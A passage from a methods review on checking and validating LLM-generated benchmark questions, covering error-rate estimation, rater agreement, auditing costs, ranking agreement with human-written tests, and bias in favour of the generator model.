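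The answers matched for 170 items, or 85%. Liu and colleagues reviewed the 30 failures by hand:

| Reason for the mismatch | Items |
|---|---|
| The question was ambiguous or poor | 16 |
| The person was wrong and the reference answer was right | 10 |
| The person was right, but the models judged the answer wrong | 4 |

Only about half of the mismatches came from bad questions, so a mismatch is a reason to recheck a question but doesn't prove that it is bad. Even with an hour available, people got ten of the other 184 questions (about 5%) wrong.

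The 16 bad questions are 8% of the sample, but the true share is probably higher, because nobody reviewed the 170 matching answers. A reader who makes the same mistake as the generator produces a match. For example, someone who has to say how much Walmart and ALDI donated would probably add the two pledges, just as the generator did. A match also doesn't show that the question needs both articles. If *f* is the share of bad items among the matches,

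residual error rate = 0.08 + 0.85 × *f*.

The result is 9.7% if *f* is 2% and 12.3% if *f* is 5%. Reviewing 50 matching items would have given a rough estimate of *f*. The 8% is a strict lower bound only if all 16 questions were bad. Liu and colleagues describe them as difficult to assess, so a few may have been sound.

### Estimating the error rate from a sample

Chance also affects the result, because another 200 items would have contained a different number of bad ones. The usual 95% confidence interval for a share *p* in a sample of *n* items is

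*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 16 bad items out of 200, this gives 4.2% to 11.8%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula makes the interval too narrow for small samples. In their simulations with 100 items, the 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a sample contains no errors, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the whole set is certain to be free of errors.

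Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours Wilson's for yes-or-no data. With *z* = 1.96, Wilson's interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For XRAG's 16 out of 200, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.0% to 12.6%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many items. An audit would need about 700 items to measure an error rate near 8% to within two percentage points.

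If an audit of *n* items finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. This is because the probability of drawing *n* good items in a row is (1 − *e*)^*n*, where *e* is the true error rate, and this probability falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*. A clean audit of 60 items shows only that the rate is probably below 5%, while a clean audit of 300 items lowers the bound to 1%. One error among the 300 items raises the bound to about 1.6%.

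Developers learn little from a small audit of a very clean question set. *The Verification Tax* (2026) found that the ability to detect errors changed sharply when the sample size times the error rate was near one. At a 1% error rate, an audit of 100 questions has a 37% chance of finding no errors.

These intervals don't account for errors that the checkers miss. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) reports that 26% of 100 re-examined human annotations of research papers were wrong, even though they had already passed a quality check. If an audit's checkers catch only 80% of the bad items and never reject a good one, an observed error rate of 8% means a true rate of 10%.

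### High agreement on rare errors

Developers often have two people check the same items and report how often the two checkers agree. When errors are rare, agreement can be high even if the checkers find different errors.

Suppose that two checkers read 200 items. They both pass 188 and both reject two, and each rejects five more that the other passes. They agree on 190 items, or 95%. But each of them rejects only 3.5% of the items, and two people who rejected that share at random would agree on

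0.965² + 0.035² = 93.2%

of the items. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement *P*ₒ with this chance agreement *P*ₑ:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ) = (0.95 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932) ≈ 0.26.

If half of the items were bad and the checkers still agreed on 95%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.90.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) gives a real example from medicine. Three people classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had assigned individuals or whole communities to treatments. About 94% of the ratings were "individual". Agreement was 84%, but kappa was only 0.04. Zec and colleagues consider such low kappa values misleading and recommend Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and was 0.88 for the same ratings.

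For checking test questions, the low kappa is often the more useful warning. In the invented example, AC1 would be 0.95, although both checkers rejected only two of the 12 items that either rejected. A developer who relied on one checker would miss many of the errors that the other would find. BenchBench's audit had the same problem. The clearest report gives the count itself, "both rejected two of 12", next to the overall agreement. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out that the usual labels for kappa, such as "substantial", do not apply to AC1, so a developer who reports AC1 should avoid them.

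In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) had medically trained annotators check questions that Llama 70B had written from textbook paragraphs. They report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.92 for judgements of validity and conclude that agreement was high, but their Fleiss' kappa, a version for several raters, averaged only 0.23. For three of the seven question formats, pairs of annotators disagreed on just 30 of 1,007 items, yet Fleiss' kappa was slightly below zero. The formula gives exactly these kappa values if the two annotators never rejected the same item.

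A low kappa can also reflect ordinary disagreement. When two of Kell and colleagues' checkers judged whether a guideline completely answered a question, kappa was 0.37 for questions written by students and 0.22 for those written by GPT-3.5. Neither "completely" nor the other ratings were rare in that study, so the checkers evidently had different ideas of what counts as an answer, which clearer instructions would remedy.

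### How much work checking takes

The table compares five manual checks. The shares kept are not comparable measures of quality, because people started from material in very different condition.

| Study | Items that people checked | Who checked them | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2,950 unfiltered drafts | A professional team | 51% |
| Gu and colleagues | 6,116 filtered items | 23 annotators, 6 engineers and 6 security auditors | 79% |
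| Colelough and colleagues | 5,543 items after format checks | Medically trained annotators | 80% |
| Krishna and colleagues | Human-written items, three months old | Annotators | 94.5% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 403 screened items | One financial expert | 99% |

Automatic verification left Gu and colleagues with 10,018 question-answer pairs. They then removed every picture whose questions four leading models could all answer, which left 6,116 pairs for manual checking. Annotators, engineers and security auditors reduced these by 21%, to 4,822, and experts selected 2,200 for the benchmark. The difficulty filter accounts for three quarters of the drop from 10,018 to 4,822. The annotators also rewrote an unreported number of pairs, so the 21% is not an error rate.

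In *FinTradeBench*, Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues (2026) present 1,400 questions about companies and their share prices. For the main experiments, they picked 450 candidates and removed 47 that were repetitive or lacked the necessary data. A financial expert then reviewed each of the other 403, judging the wording, the reference answer, the supporting data, the list of relevant financial indicators, and whether the company and date were right, and accepted 400.

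Agrawal and colleagues warn that this high pass rate reflects the earlier screening and doesn't apply to all 1,400 questions. A computer science student screened the larger set only for catastrophic failures and had 42 answers regenerated. One of those answers discussed other companies when the question was about Walmart. The expert's review has no sampling error because it covered every item, but with only one reviewer, there is no way to estimate what the expert missed.

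Colelough and colleagues found 1,090 bad items among their 5,543, or 19.7%. Checkers gave 98.8% of all the items the highest score for relevance, so most of the bad ones must have looked plausible. Checkers flagged about 43% of the questions that asked for a list, compared with 11% of those that required several steps of reasoning. A list is wrong if it omits one entry or includes one too many, and finding an omission means reading the whole passage. XRAG's set questions have the same weakness.

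Each judgement took 2.05 minutes on average, although that figure includes a different task. Two people checked 45% of the items and one person checked the rest, for a total of about 8,040 judgements and 275 hours of work. Each item came from a single paragraph, so checking a question against two long articles should take several times as long, and answering it blind should take even longer. At one question an hour, XRAG's second check of 200 items could have taken up to 200 hours, and the same check of all 1,500 would have taken one person about nine months of full-time work.

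A finished set also needs rechecking as it ages. When Krishna and colleagues had the FRAMES questions rechecked after three months, annotators also looked at whether the listed Wikipedia pages still supported the answers. They removed 5.5% of the questions, or about 48 if the 824 published questions are those that remained. At a constant rate, a fifth of the questions would go out of date in a year. The loss should slow, because the questions whose answers are most likely to change drop out first, and many of the others include dates that keep their answers from changing.

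### The cost of each question that survives

A developer pays for every draft but can use only the good ones. The cost of a usable item is therefore

cost per kept item = (generation cost + review cost) / yield.

Kell and colleagues report the figures needed to compare the cost of questions written by people and by a model. Medical students wrote questions for $2.55 each, while GPT-3.5's cost almost nothing. Checking cost $1.21 per question in both cases. Yields were low, at 22.2% for the students and 13.0% for GPT-3.5, because checkers kept only questions that a doctor might plausibly ask and that the guideline completely answered. Each good question therefore cost about $17 from the students ($3.76 / 0.222) and about $9 from GPT-3.5 ($1.21 / 0.130).

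For the textbook questions, Colelough and colleagues estimated that generating an item cost about $0.28 and checking it once cost $0.68, assuming wages of $20 an hour. With repeated checks included, each good item cost about $1.60.

Multi-document questions cost more. Suppose a draft costs 35 cents and a checker paid $20 an hour needs eight minutes to read two articles, which adds about $2.70. With XRAG's yield of 51%, each question kept costs about $6. If a second person at the same wage then spends an hour answering each one blind, and 8% of the questions fail, the cost rises to (6 + 20) / 0.92, or about $28. This is why most developers can afford blind answers only for a sample.

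Under the same assumptions, a generator that raised the yield from 51% to 90% would be worth up to about $2.70 per draft, nearly eight times the original 35 cents. Some evidence suggests that questions from newer models need less checking. In *TS-Skill* (2026), a benchmark of questions about data that change over time, automatic checks sent 41.6% of the items to human reviewers when Qwen3-8B was the generator and 14.3% when GPT-5.4 was. The researchers also changed the checking model, so a more lenient checker could explain part of the drop. But reviewers who did not know which model had written the accepted items rated GPT-5.4's highest, which suggests that much of the improvement was real.

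### How clean a test has to be

A simple formula gives the effect of the remaining bad items on a model's score. Let *e* be the residual error rate and *a* a model's accuracy on the sound items. Let *m* be the probability that the model's answer matches the reference answer on a bad item. Then

observed score = (1 − *e*)*a* + *em*.

If 8% of the items are bad, a model with 90% accuracy scores 82.8% when *m* is 0 and 85.2% when *m* is 0.3.

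The value of *m* varies widely. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a collection of scanned documents in which about 10.5% of the labels are wrong. One model still scores 98.8%, so if the test set has the same error rate, the model must reproduce at least 89% of the wrong labels. It can do this partly because 35.2% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) shows the opposite. The task is to choose the meaning a word has in a sentence. Experts had corrected the labels of 211 items, which changed 190 of GPT-5.5's answers from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. GPT-5.5 had therefore matched at most 21 of the old labels, so *m* is at most 10%.

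Correcting a test can also change many individual results without changing the total score much. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studied image benchmarks that developers had filtered for difficulty. After correction, one model passed 26% of the questions it had originally failed and failed 13% of those it had originally passed. About 18% of its results changed, but its score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%.

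When comparing models, a developer cares more about their order than about the exact scores. If two models have the same *m*, bad items shrink the difference between them slightly but never reverse it. The order changes only if the worse model matches wrong reference answers more often. Let *d* be the better model's lead on sound items and *h* the worse model's lead in matching wrong answers. The better model stays ahead as long as

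*e* < *d* / (*d* + *h*).

The table gives the highest residual error rate at which the order is still correct.

| Lead on sound items | *h* = 10 points | *h* = 30 points | *h* = 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9.1% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| 2 points | 16.7% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| 5 points | 33.3% | 14.3% | 4.8% |

The last column shows the worst possible case, in which the worse model matches every wrong answer and the better model matches none. Even then, the models stay in the correct order if the residual error rate is a little below the difference that the developer wants to detect. A large *h* is most likely when one of the tested models also wrote the questions.

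GPT-4o, which generated XRAG's questions, also scored highest on them. When given the two supporting articles, it scored 7.2 points higher than Amazon's Nova Pro, which came second. Liu and colleagues warn that the results may be biased in GPT-4o's favour. If 8% of the items are bad and GPT-4o matched their wrong answers 30 percentage points more often than Nova Pro did, this would account for 2.4 points of its lead. Explaining the whole lead would require a gap of about 90 percentage points. Bad items alone are therefore unlikely to have put GPT-4o first, although its own questions may also have been easier for it to answer.

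Correcting a benchmark changed the ranking of models in some studies but not in others. According to *BigO(Bench)* (2025), Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the full ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests did not change the order of the models, and that models changed places only after the researchers raised the share of mislabelled items. *TPS-CalcBench* (2026) compares a noisy set of 810 engineering problems with a cleaned set of 420. GPT-5.2 ranked first on both, but GPT-5.1 and GLM-5 changed places. This change may be partly due to the different selection of problems.

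*RePOPE* (2025) reports a much larger change. The original benchmark asks whether an object appears in a picture, and its wrong labels were unevenly divided between "yes" and "no". When the researchers corrected the labels, the scores of models that tended to say "yes" changed more than those of the others, and some models fell from near the top of the ranking to the bottom. A developer should therefore check whether the remaining errors fall mostly on one kind of answer, even if there are few of them.

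Removing bad questions does not help if the test is too small. When two models answer the same *n* questions, the developer can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √*n*. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the questions, a 1,000-question test gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.8 points around the measured difference. Under the same assumption, detecting a two-point lead half the time would take about 1,900 questions, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,900. *The Verification Tax* compares three pairs of models by their published scores on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and finds no detectable difference within any pair.

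A developer with 400 questions can therefore expect to detect leads of about five points. If fewer than 4.8% of the questions still contain errors after cleaning, those errors can't reverse the order of two models that far apart, even in the worst case. Reducing the error rate to 1% would make the scores more accurate, but 400 questions would still be too few to distinguish models two points apart.

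## Testing the cleaned set against a human-written one

Even with a perfect answer key, a model-written test can be a poor substitute for a human-written one. If systems can answer every question by copying a sentence, they all score near 100% and the developer can't tell which is best. A substitute must be about as hard as the human-written test, contain the kinds of questions real users ask, and rank systems in the same order.

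Whether a cleaned set needs to rank systems correctly or also give accurate scores depends on its purpose. A developer choosing between two assistants needs the right order and can tolerate scores that are all ten points too high, but one who has promised that an assistant answers 90% of staff questions correctly needs accurate scores. In either case, the developer can check the cleaned set by running the same systems on it and on the human-written set and comparing the results.

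### Generated questions are often easier

Gill and colleagues compared their generated versions of DROP and CondaQA with the originals. Some invalid questions had survived the filtering, so one of the researchers removed them. Three online workers then answered each remaining question, which stayed in the set only if at least two agreed. This step produced 1,242 answers, including those for edited versions of the items, and cost $1,744. Five models answered the generated questions and human-written questions about the same passages. The DROP scores give partial credit for answers that share words with the reference answer.

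| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the generator) | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions, by 7 points on average for CondaQA and 21 for DROP.

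The DROP gap is probably exaggerated. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the human-written sample but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test, close to its 84.8 on the generated questions. The sample contained only questions for which other researchers had also written a version with an extra reasoning step, and these seem to be unusually hard. Gill and colleagues checked whether numeric answers, which get no partial credit, made the sample harder. Numeric answers can't fully explain the difficulty, because they made up 77% of the answers in the sample and 97% in the generated set.

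The CondaQA sample is more typical, since o3-mini scored 72.4 on both the sample and the full development set. But the generated version has only 59 questions, so one more correct answer raises a score by 1.7 points. The researchers also applied the agreement filter only to the generated questions. A question on which three people give different answers may be ambiguous or just difficult, and removing both kinds makes a test easier.

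CondaQA also has a stricter measure. Each question comes with four versions of its passage, such as a paraphrase and a version without the negation, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for all four. On this measure, Llama 3.3 scored 51.2% on the human-written set and 36.4% on the generated one, while GPT-4o, o3-mini and GPT-4 Turbo scored 6 to 10 points higher on the generated set.

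Reading the generated questions would not have revealed that they were easier. Gill and colleagues asked 16 language-processing researchers and doctoral students to imagine they were building a benchmark. Participants compared pairs of human-written and generated items and chose the one in each pair that followed the specification better. For CondaQA's paraphrases, they preferred the generated version in 32% of cases and the human one in 19%. They also slightly preferred the generated questions for both tests. The exception was DROP's edited questions, where they preferred the human version by 34% to 19%.

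The generated items were simpler and followed the instructions more literally, while human writers had added what Gill and colleagues call "extra flair". Human-written CondaQA questions averaged 27 words, and generated ones averaged 18. Annotators who check items against a list of rules will tend to favor the simpler ones, so a developer needs to run models on the set before concluding that it is hard enough.

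### Hard questions and broken questions

Two other projects found generated questions harder. In the FRAMES trial, after researchers removed the hallucinated questions, the model that had generated the set answered only about 32% of the rest correctly. Shashidhar and colleagues used YourBench to recreate seven subjects of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, from a few Wikipedia pages per subject. The recreation cost less than $15 and involved no human annotation. Eight open models from the Llama and Qwen families averaged 73.1% on the original questions and 64.7% on the recreated ones.

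This drop comes almost entirely from two subjects. The table gives the average of the eight models' published scores in each.

| Subject | Original | Copy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science | 83.4% | 47.7% | −35.7 |
| World religions | 81.1% | 52.7% | −28.4 |
| Astronomy | 75.3% | 66.7% | −8.6 |
| International law | 79.4% | 77.2% | −2.3 |
| Nutrition | 75.3% | 77.7% | +2.4 |
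| Virology | 51.4% | 57.8% | +6.4 |
| Anatomy | 65.6% | 73.2% | +7.6 |

Without social science and world religions, the copy would be about one point easier than the original. In social science, seven of the eight models scored between 46% and 52% on the copy, compared with between 80% and 92% on the original. Strong and weak models hit the same limit, which could mean that many of the questions have wrong answer keys or more than one correct option.

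The score formula from the manual-checking section gives an idea of how many. Qwen2.5 72B scored 91% on the original social science questions and 52% on the copy. If the sound questions in the copy were as easy for it as the originals, and it matched a quarter of the wrong keys, then

*e* = (0.91 − 0.52) / (0.91 − 0.25) ≈ 59%

of the questions would be bad. This is probably too high. Some of the questions may ask about details that appear on the chosen Wikipedia pages and that few models remember, which would make them hard but valid. Shashidhar and colleagues report no human check of the copied questions, so the scores alone can't settle it.

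FRAMES and YourBench do not necessarily contradict Gill and colleagues. The FRAMES questions drew on several articles, which makes them legitimately harder, but some ambiguous questions may have remained. Of the three sets, Gill and colleagues' was checked most by humans and was also the easiest relative to its human-written counterpart. Some of the difficulty of the other two sets may therefore come from errors that nobody removed.

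Low discrimination is one sign of a broken question. Discrimination measures whether the models that answer a question correctly also do well on the rest of the test. A hard but sound question should have high discrimination, while a question with a wrong key often has low or negative discrimination. Zheng and colleagues found that generators with more rejected items also wrote less discriminating questions (a correlation of −0.62), and suggest that many generated sets look hard because their items are invalid or ambiguous. That correlation is based on only six generators, and Llama 4 Maverick is an exception, with 10.9% of its items rejected but the second-highest discrimination. An easier and more direct check is to have a person answer 50 questions that the best models got wrong. If the person agrees with the answer key on most of them, the set is hard because its questions are difficult,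 not because they are flawed.

### Ranking the same systems

Researchers usually measure ranking agreement with Kendall's tau. Take every pair of systems and check whether the two tests put them in the same order. If *C* pairs agree and *D* disagree among *n* systems, then without ties

τ = (*C* − *D*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2].

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. In Gill and colleagues' results, the five models keep their order on DROP, so tau is 1. On CondaQA, only four of the ten pairs of models keep their order, and tau is −0.2. GPT-4o moves from last place to first, and GPT-4 Turbo moves from second to fourth.

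Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. The CondaQA reversal is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because all five models scored within 8 points of each other on the generated set. The difference between two models' scores on 59 questions has a margin of error of about 11 points if exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions.

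*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested search-based assistants on four collections of documents. Two have public question sets based on Wikipedia: SQuAD, with questions about specific facts, and ASQA, with deliberately ambiguous ones. The other two, Launchpad and Sales, cover the software company Pega's products, and their human-written questions come from real conversations with its internal assistants. Each human-written set had between 94 and 100 questions. GPT-4o wrote another 100 for each collection, each from a single document, and the researchers left these unfiltered to see how a simple method performs.

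In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers, and only the search settings changed. The four systems received up to one, five or ten passages, or ten passages however weakly they matched the question. Agreement between the generated and human-written sets was moderate to high on most measures. Averaged over the four collections, tau was 0.84 when the researchers scored answers by BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference answer. It was 0.67 for ROUGE, a similar measure, and for similarity of meaning.

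The average for context precision, which rewards a search system for ranking relevant passages first, was only 0.08. The top passage was usually enough to answer a generated question, so the number of passages hardly mattered. The system with a single passage did clearly worse on most of the human-written sets. A developer who relied on the generated questions might limit the assistant to one passage to save money and then find that it answers real users' questions poorly.

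The second experiment kept the search settings the same and varied the answering model among GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model, though the Llama model was missing for Sales. Agreement between the rankings was inconsistent, with low or negative values of tau for several combinations of collection and measure. Wrong reference answers can't fully explain this, because the rankings also differed on measures that ignore the reference answer. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the generated questions were simpler and more specific, and that this affects models with different writing styles more than it affects search settings.

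Some of the disagreement could come from the human-written sets. SQuAD's reference answers average four words and those for Sales average 204, so a measure of shared words favors short answers on SQuAD and long ones on Sales. The answers for Launchpad and Sales are also only partly human-written, since an expert edited them from an assistant's output.

### How much agreement to expect

With so few systems, tau can take only a few values. Four systems form six pairs, so one swapped pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. With five systems, each swapped pair lowers it by 0.2. The average of 0.84 is about what two perfect rankings of four systems and two with one swapped pair would give. A random order of four systems has a one-in-six chance of reaching at least 0.67. Van Elburg and colleagues ran no significance tests because there were so few systems.

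Two human-written sets would not always rank models identically either. Suppose one model is truly three points better than another, and exactly one of the two is right on 20% of the questions. A set of 100 questions then ranks them correctly about 75% of the time. Two independent sets of 100 give the same order about 62% of the time, so the expected tau for this pair is 0.62 − 0.38, or roughly 0.25, even though neither set is flawed. If the true difference is ten points, the expected tau rises to about 0.96.

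This may explain part of the contrast between the two experiments. Giving an assistant one passage instead of five is a large change, while two language models can easily differ by only a few points. A developer with 200 real questions can measure the effect by splitting them into random halves and calculating tau between the rankings the halves produce. If tau is only 0.4, a generated set of 100 questions that also reaches 0.4 against either half agrees with it as well as another 100 human-written questions would.

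Shashidhar and colleagues report perfect agreement for their MMLU copy. They used Spearman's rho, which for *n* systems and rank differences *d* is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)].

Rho was 1.00 for the eight models' average scores. Averages recalculated from the subject scores give the same value, but the averages printed in the paper would give 0.93 because some of them do not match the subject scores beside them.

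The models were easy to rank because their scores on the original questions ranged from 50% (Llama 2 7B) to 85% (Qwen2.5 72B). Luck probably helped to order the models with close scores, since second, third and fourth place on the copy are only about half a point apart and each average has a standard error of about one point. A developer choosing between two leading models needs to detect differences this small, and the perfect correlation does not show that the copy can.

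Across all 56 combinations of model and subject, rho was only 0.30, mostly because some subjects became harder or easier in the copy. Within social science, where the scores changed most, the order of the eight models still has a rho of 0.88. A generated test can therefore rank models fairly well within a subject and still mislead readers about which subjects the models are weak in. Someone who used the copy to decide which subject to train a model on next would choose social science, in which seven of the eight models had scored at least 80% on the original exam.

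None of these comparisons tested multi-document questions. Gill and colleagues used single passages, van Elburg and colleagues generated each question from one document, and MMLU provides no documents. The results may be worse for multi-document questions, which are more likely to be wrong, although a well-made set of them could separate strong systems better.

### Bias towards the generator

A generated test can favour the model that wrote it. If the model misreads a document, it may put the error into the answer key, then repeat it when tested and be marked correct. It may also be more accurate on questions written in its own style, or write questions on topics where it makes few errors. Other models from the same company can benefit too.

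The score formula separates the effect of wrong keys from the others. Let *t* be the advantage that style and topics give the generator on sound items, compared with an equally good model. Let *h* be how much more often it matches the wrong keys. With a share *e* of bad items, the generator's undeserved lead is

(1 − *e*)*t* + *eh*.

Suppose that *t* is 2 points, *h* is 50 points and 10% of the items are bad. The lead is 1.8 + 5, or 6.8 points. Cleaning the set until only 1% of the items are bad reduces the lead to about 2.5 points. Further cleaning hardly helps, because most of the remaining lead comes from sound items that suit the generator.

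*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects separately for seven models. Each model wrote a mathematics test and a test of language understanding, and all seven took every test. Because the tests differed in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's score by the group's average, then compared this ratio with the same ratio on a human-written benchmark, MATH or MMLU-Pro. On average, a model's ratio was 0.103 higher on its own mathematics test than on the human-written benchmark, and 0.058 higher on its own language test. If the group averages 60%, these differences are about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

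To isolate the effect of wrong answer keys, Yuan and colleagues kept the human-written questions and replaced only the answers with the model's. To isolate the effect of style, they had the model reword the human-written questions and kept the human answers. To isolate the effect of topics, they had o3-mini, as a stand-in for human annotators, reword and answer the model's questions.

| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
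|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Topics | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Total bias, measured directly | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The three effects add up to more than the total, so they must overlap, but wrong keys are clearly the largest. Checking answers by hand should therefore also remove most of the bias. The estimate for topics is less certain because o3-mini has biases and makes mistakes of its own.

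Gill and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their generator, GPT-4 Turbo, was also tested, but human workers supplied the reference answers. It gained 3 points on the generated CondaQA questions, compared with an average of 8 for the other four models, and 22.5 on DROP, compared with 20. There is no consistent sign that it benefited from having written the questions. GPT-4o, from the same company, gained the most on CondaQA, which might be due to its relation to GPT-4 Turbo or just chance in a small set.

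In *RAGalyst*, Gao, Pham and colleagues (2025) found little bias in favor of the model that wrote the questions. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B each generated 500 questions from military documents, then answered all three sets with the help of a search system. Only Qwen3 got its highest score for answer correctness on its own set.

This comparison is unreliable because the sets may differ in difficulty. A model can be biased towards its own questions and still score higher on an easier set it did not write. A better measure is each model's lead over the other two on its own set, minus its average lead over them on the sets it did not write. By this measure, the published scores support Gao and colleagues' conclusion. The advantage in correctness is −0.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, −0.3 for Gemini and 0.8 for Qwen3.

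The results for faithfulness, which measures how well the retrieved text supports an answer, are less reassuring. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini each have an advantage of about 5 points on their own questions, while Qwen3 has a disadvantage of 1.5. Gao and colleagues mention that Gemini had its best faithfulness score on its own set, but the same was true of GPT-4o-mini. Wrong answer keys can't explain these differences, because the measure does not use the reference answer. Three models and one subject are too few to show whether the effect is general.

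Yuan and colleagues probably found more bias than Gao and colleagues because a generator has to solve a mathematics problem to write its key, and it tends to make the same mistakes when it solves the problem again. Gao and colleagues' generator could read the answer in a single passage, and an automatic filter then removed unsupported items, so few keys were wrong and *eh* was small. Multi-document questions probably lie in between, since the generator is given the facts but can combine them wrongly.

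The bias can also affect the search component. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) describes search-engine test collections in which GPT-4 or the older model T5 wrote the queries.

 FIXME

<!-- Editing note: delete the stray word "FIXME" at the end of the paragraph above. -->

Search systems tended to score higher on these generated queries, whichever model wrote them, than on real ones. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* also reports a systematic advantage for search systems built on the same model that wrote the queries. The bias shifted some systems, but the rankings still agreed moderately to highly with those from human-made collections.

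If the generator also grades the answers, the grading can further bias the scores in its favour. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) therefore defines separate biases for writing a test and judging answers, and measures each by how much higher a model ranks itself than its peers rank it. A developer who uses one model for both jobs can't tell from the final scores which job caused the bias.

Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias by using several generators. The models pool topic ideas, reword each other's questions, and revise their answer keys after seeing how the others answered. The method then combines the tests and gives more weight to those whose results agree with the combined test. The average correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. A mistake that all the generators share would survive, because the combined test contains it too. The simplest precaution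 is to leave the generator and closely related models out of the comparison, or at least check whether the ranking changes on questions written by another company's model.

### Realistic and varied questions

Real users often ask short, vague questions, while generators tend to write precise ones. One human-written question in van Elburg and colleagues' study asks how many state parks Virginia has. A generated question for the same collection asks which award Ethan Peck won at the 2009 Sonoma International Film Festival. The details in the second question nearly identify the page the search system has to find.

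A language model's quality scores are a bad way to measure realism. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate their generated questions and COVID-QA, a set of questions that biomedical specialists wrote about scientific articles. The generated questions scored 0.994 on answerability, and the specialists' questions scored 0.620. But the pipeline had already discarded generated questions that failed the same measure, so the rest were bound to score well, and the result does not show that they are better test questions.

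*Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings* (Filice, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents DataMorgana, a tool that generates questions to match what developers expect. The developer defines categories, such as question type (factual or open-ended), phrasing (natural sentences or search keywords) and user expertise (expert or novice), and sets how often each option should occur. For each item, the tool draws a document and one option from each category and puts them all into the prompt.

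To imitate COVID-QA, Filice and colleagues asked the tool for short, natural questions that a clinical researcher might ask, some factual and some open-ended. It produced questions such as "When do RSV infections peak in children?", which resemble those that specialists wrote for COVID-QA, such as "Where did SARS-CoV-2 originate?" With a fixed prompt, the same model wrote longer questions full of detail.

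DataMorgana's questions also varied more than those from the fixed prompt. Filice and colleagues counted how many questions contained a four-word sequence that appeared in another question. The share fell from 92% to 37% for the COVID articles and from 99% to 48% for a government agency's internal reports. Repetition matters because 1,000 questions built on the same few patterns test fewer abilities than 1,000 varied ones.

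Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also generated the questions, rated the answerability of the varied questions between 0.82 and 0.95, compared with 0.96 to 1.00 for those from the fixed prompt. These are average ratings, not shares of answerable questions, but they suggest that a varied set needs more checking. Filice and colleagues did not evaluate the answers or test whether systems rank the same on these questions as on human-written ones. The categories are also only as realistic as the developer's idea of the users, so a sample of real questions is the best guide to setting them.

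Developers can also ask the generator for harder questions. Sordo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR-E*, describe a system that writes questions from lists of topics, without source documents. They compared 1,500 of its questions with 1,500 from Mintaka, a human-written set of general-knowledge questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much weaker Llama 2 13B answered both sets, and a judge model scored their answers out of 10.

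On the English questions, Gemini averaged 8.17 on the human-written set and 9.43 on the basic generated one. Removing similar questions lowered Gemini's score on the generated set to 9.14, and rewriting the rest to make them harder lowered it to 8.74. Llama scored 5.69 on the human-written set and 6.78 on the final generated one. The gap between the two models was 2.5 points on the human-written set and 2.0 on the final generated one, so the generated set is slightly less useful for distinguishing them.

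Two question sets can have similar average scores but be difficult in different ways. On the Italian questions, Llama scored 4.28 overall on the human-written set and 4.35 on the generated one. But the judge rated its answers to the generated questions as less accurate and more relevant, and these differences largely cancelled out. Gemini models wrote, filtered and judged the questions and answers, and one of the two tested models was also a Gemini, so bias may have affected the comparison. The instruction to rewrite questions until models fail is also risky, because a model can easily follow it by making questions unclear, and no person checked the results.

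For Italian, machine-translating the human-written English questions worked at least as well as generating new ones. Gemini scored 8.00 on the professionally translated Italian set, 8.23 on the machine-translated set and 8.58 on the generated set. Llama's scores on the machine-translated and generated sets were both within 0.1 points of its score on the professionally translated set. A developer who already has good questions in one language may do better to translate them than to generate new ones, if the questions make sense to users in the other country.

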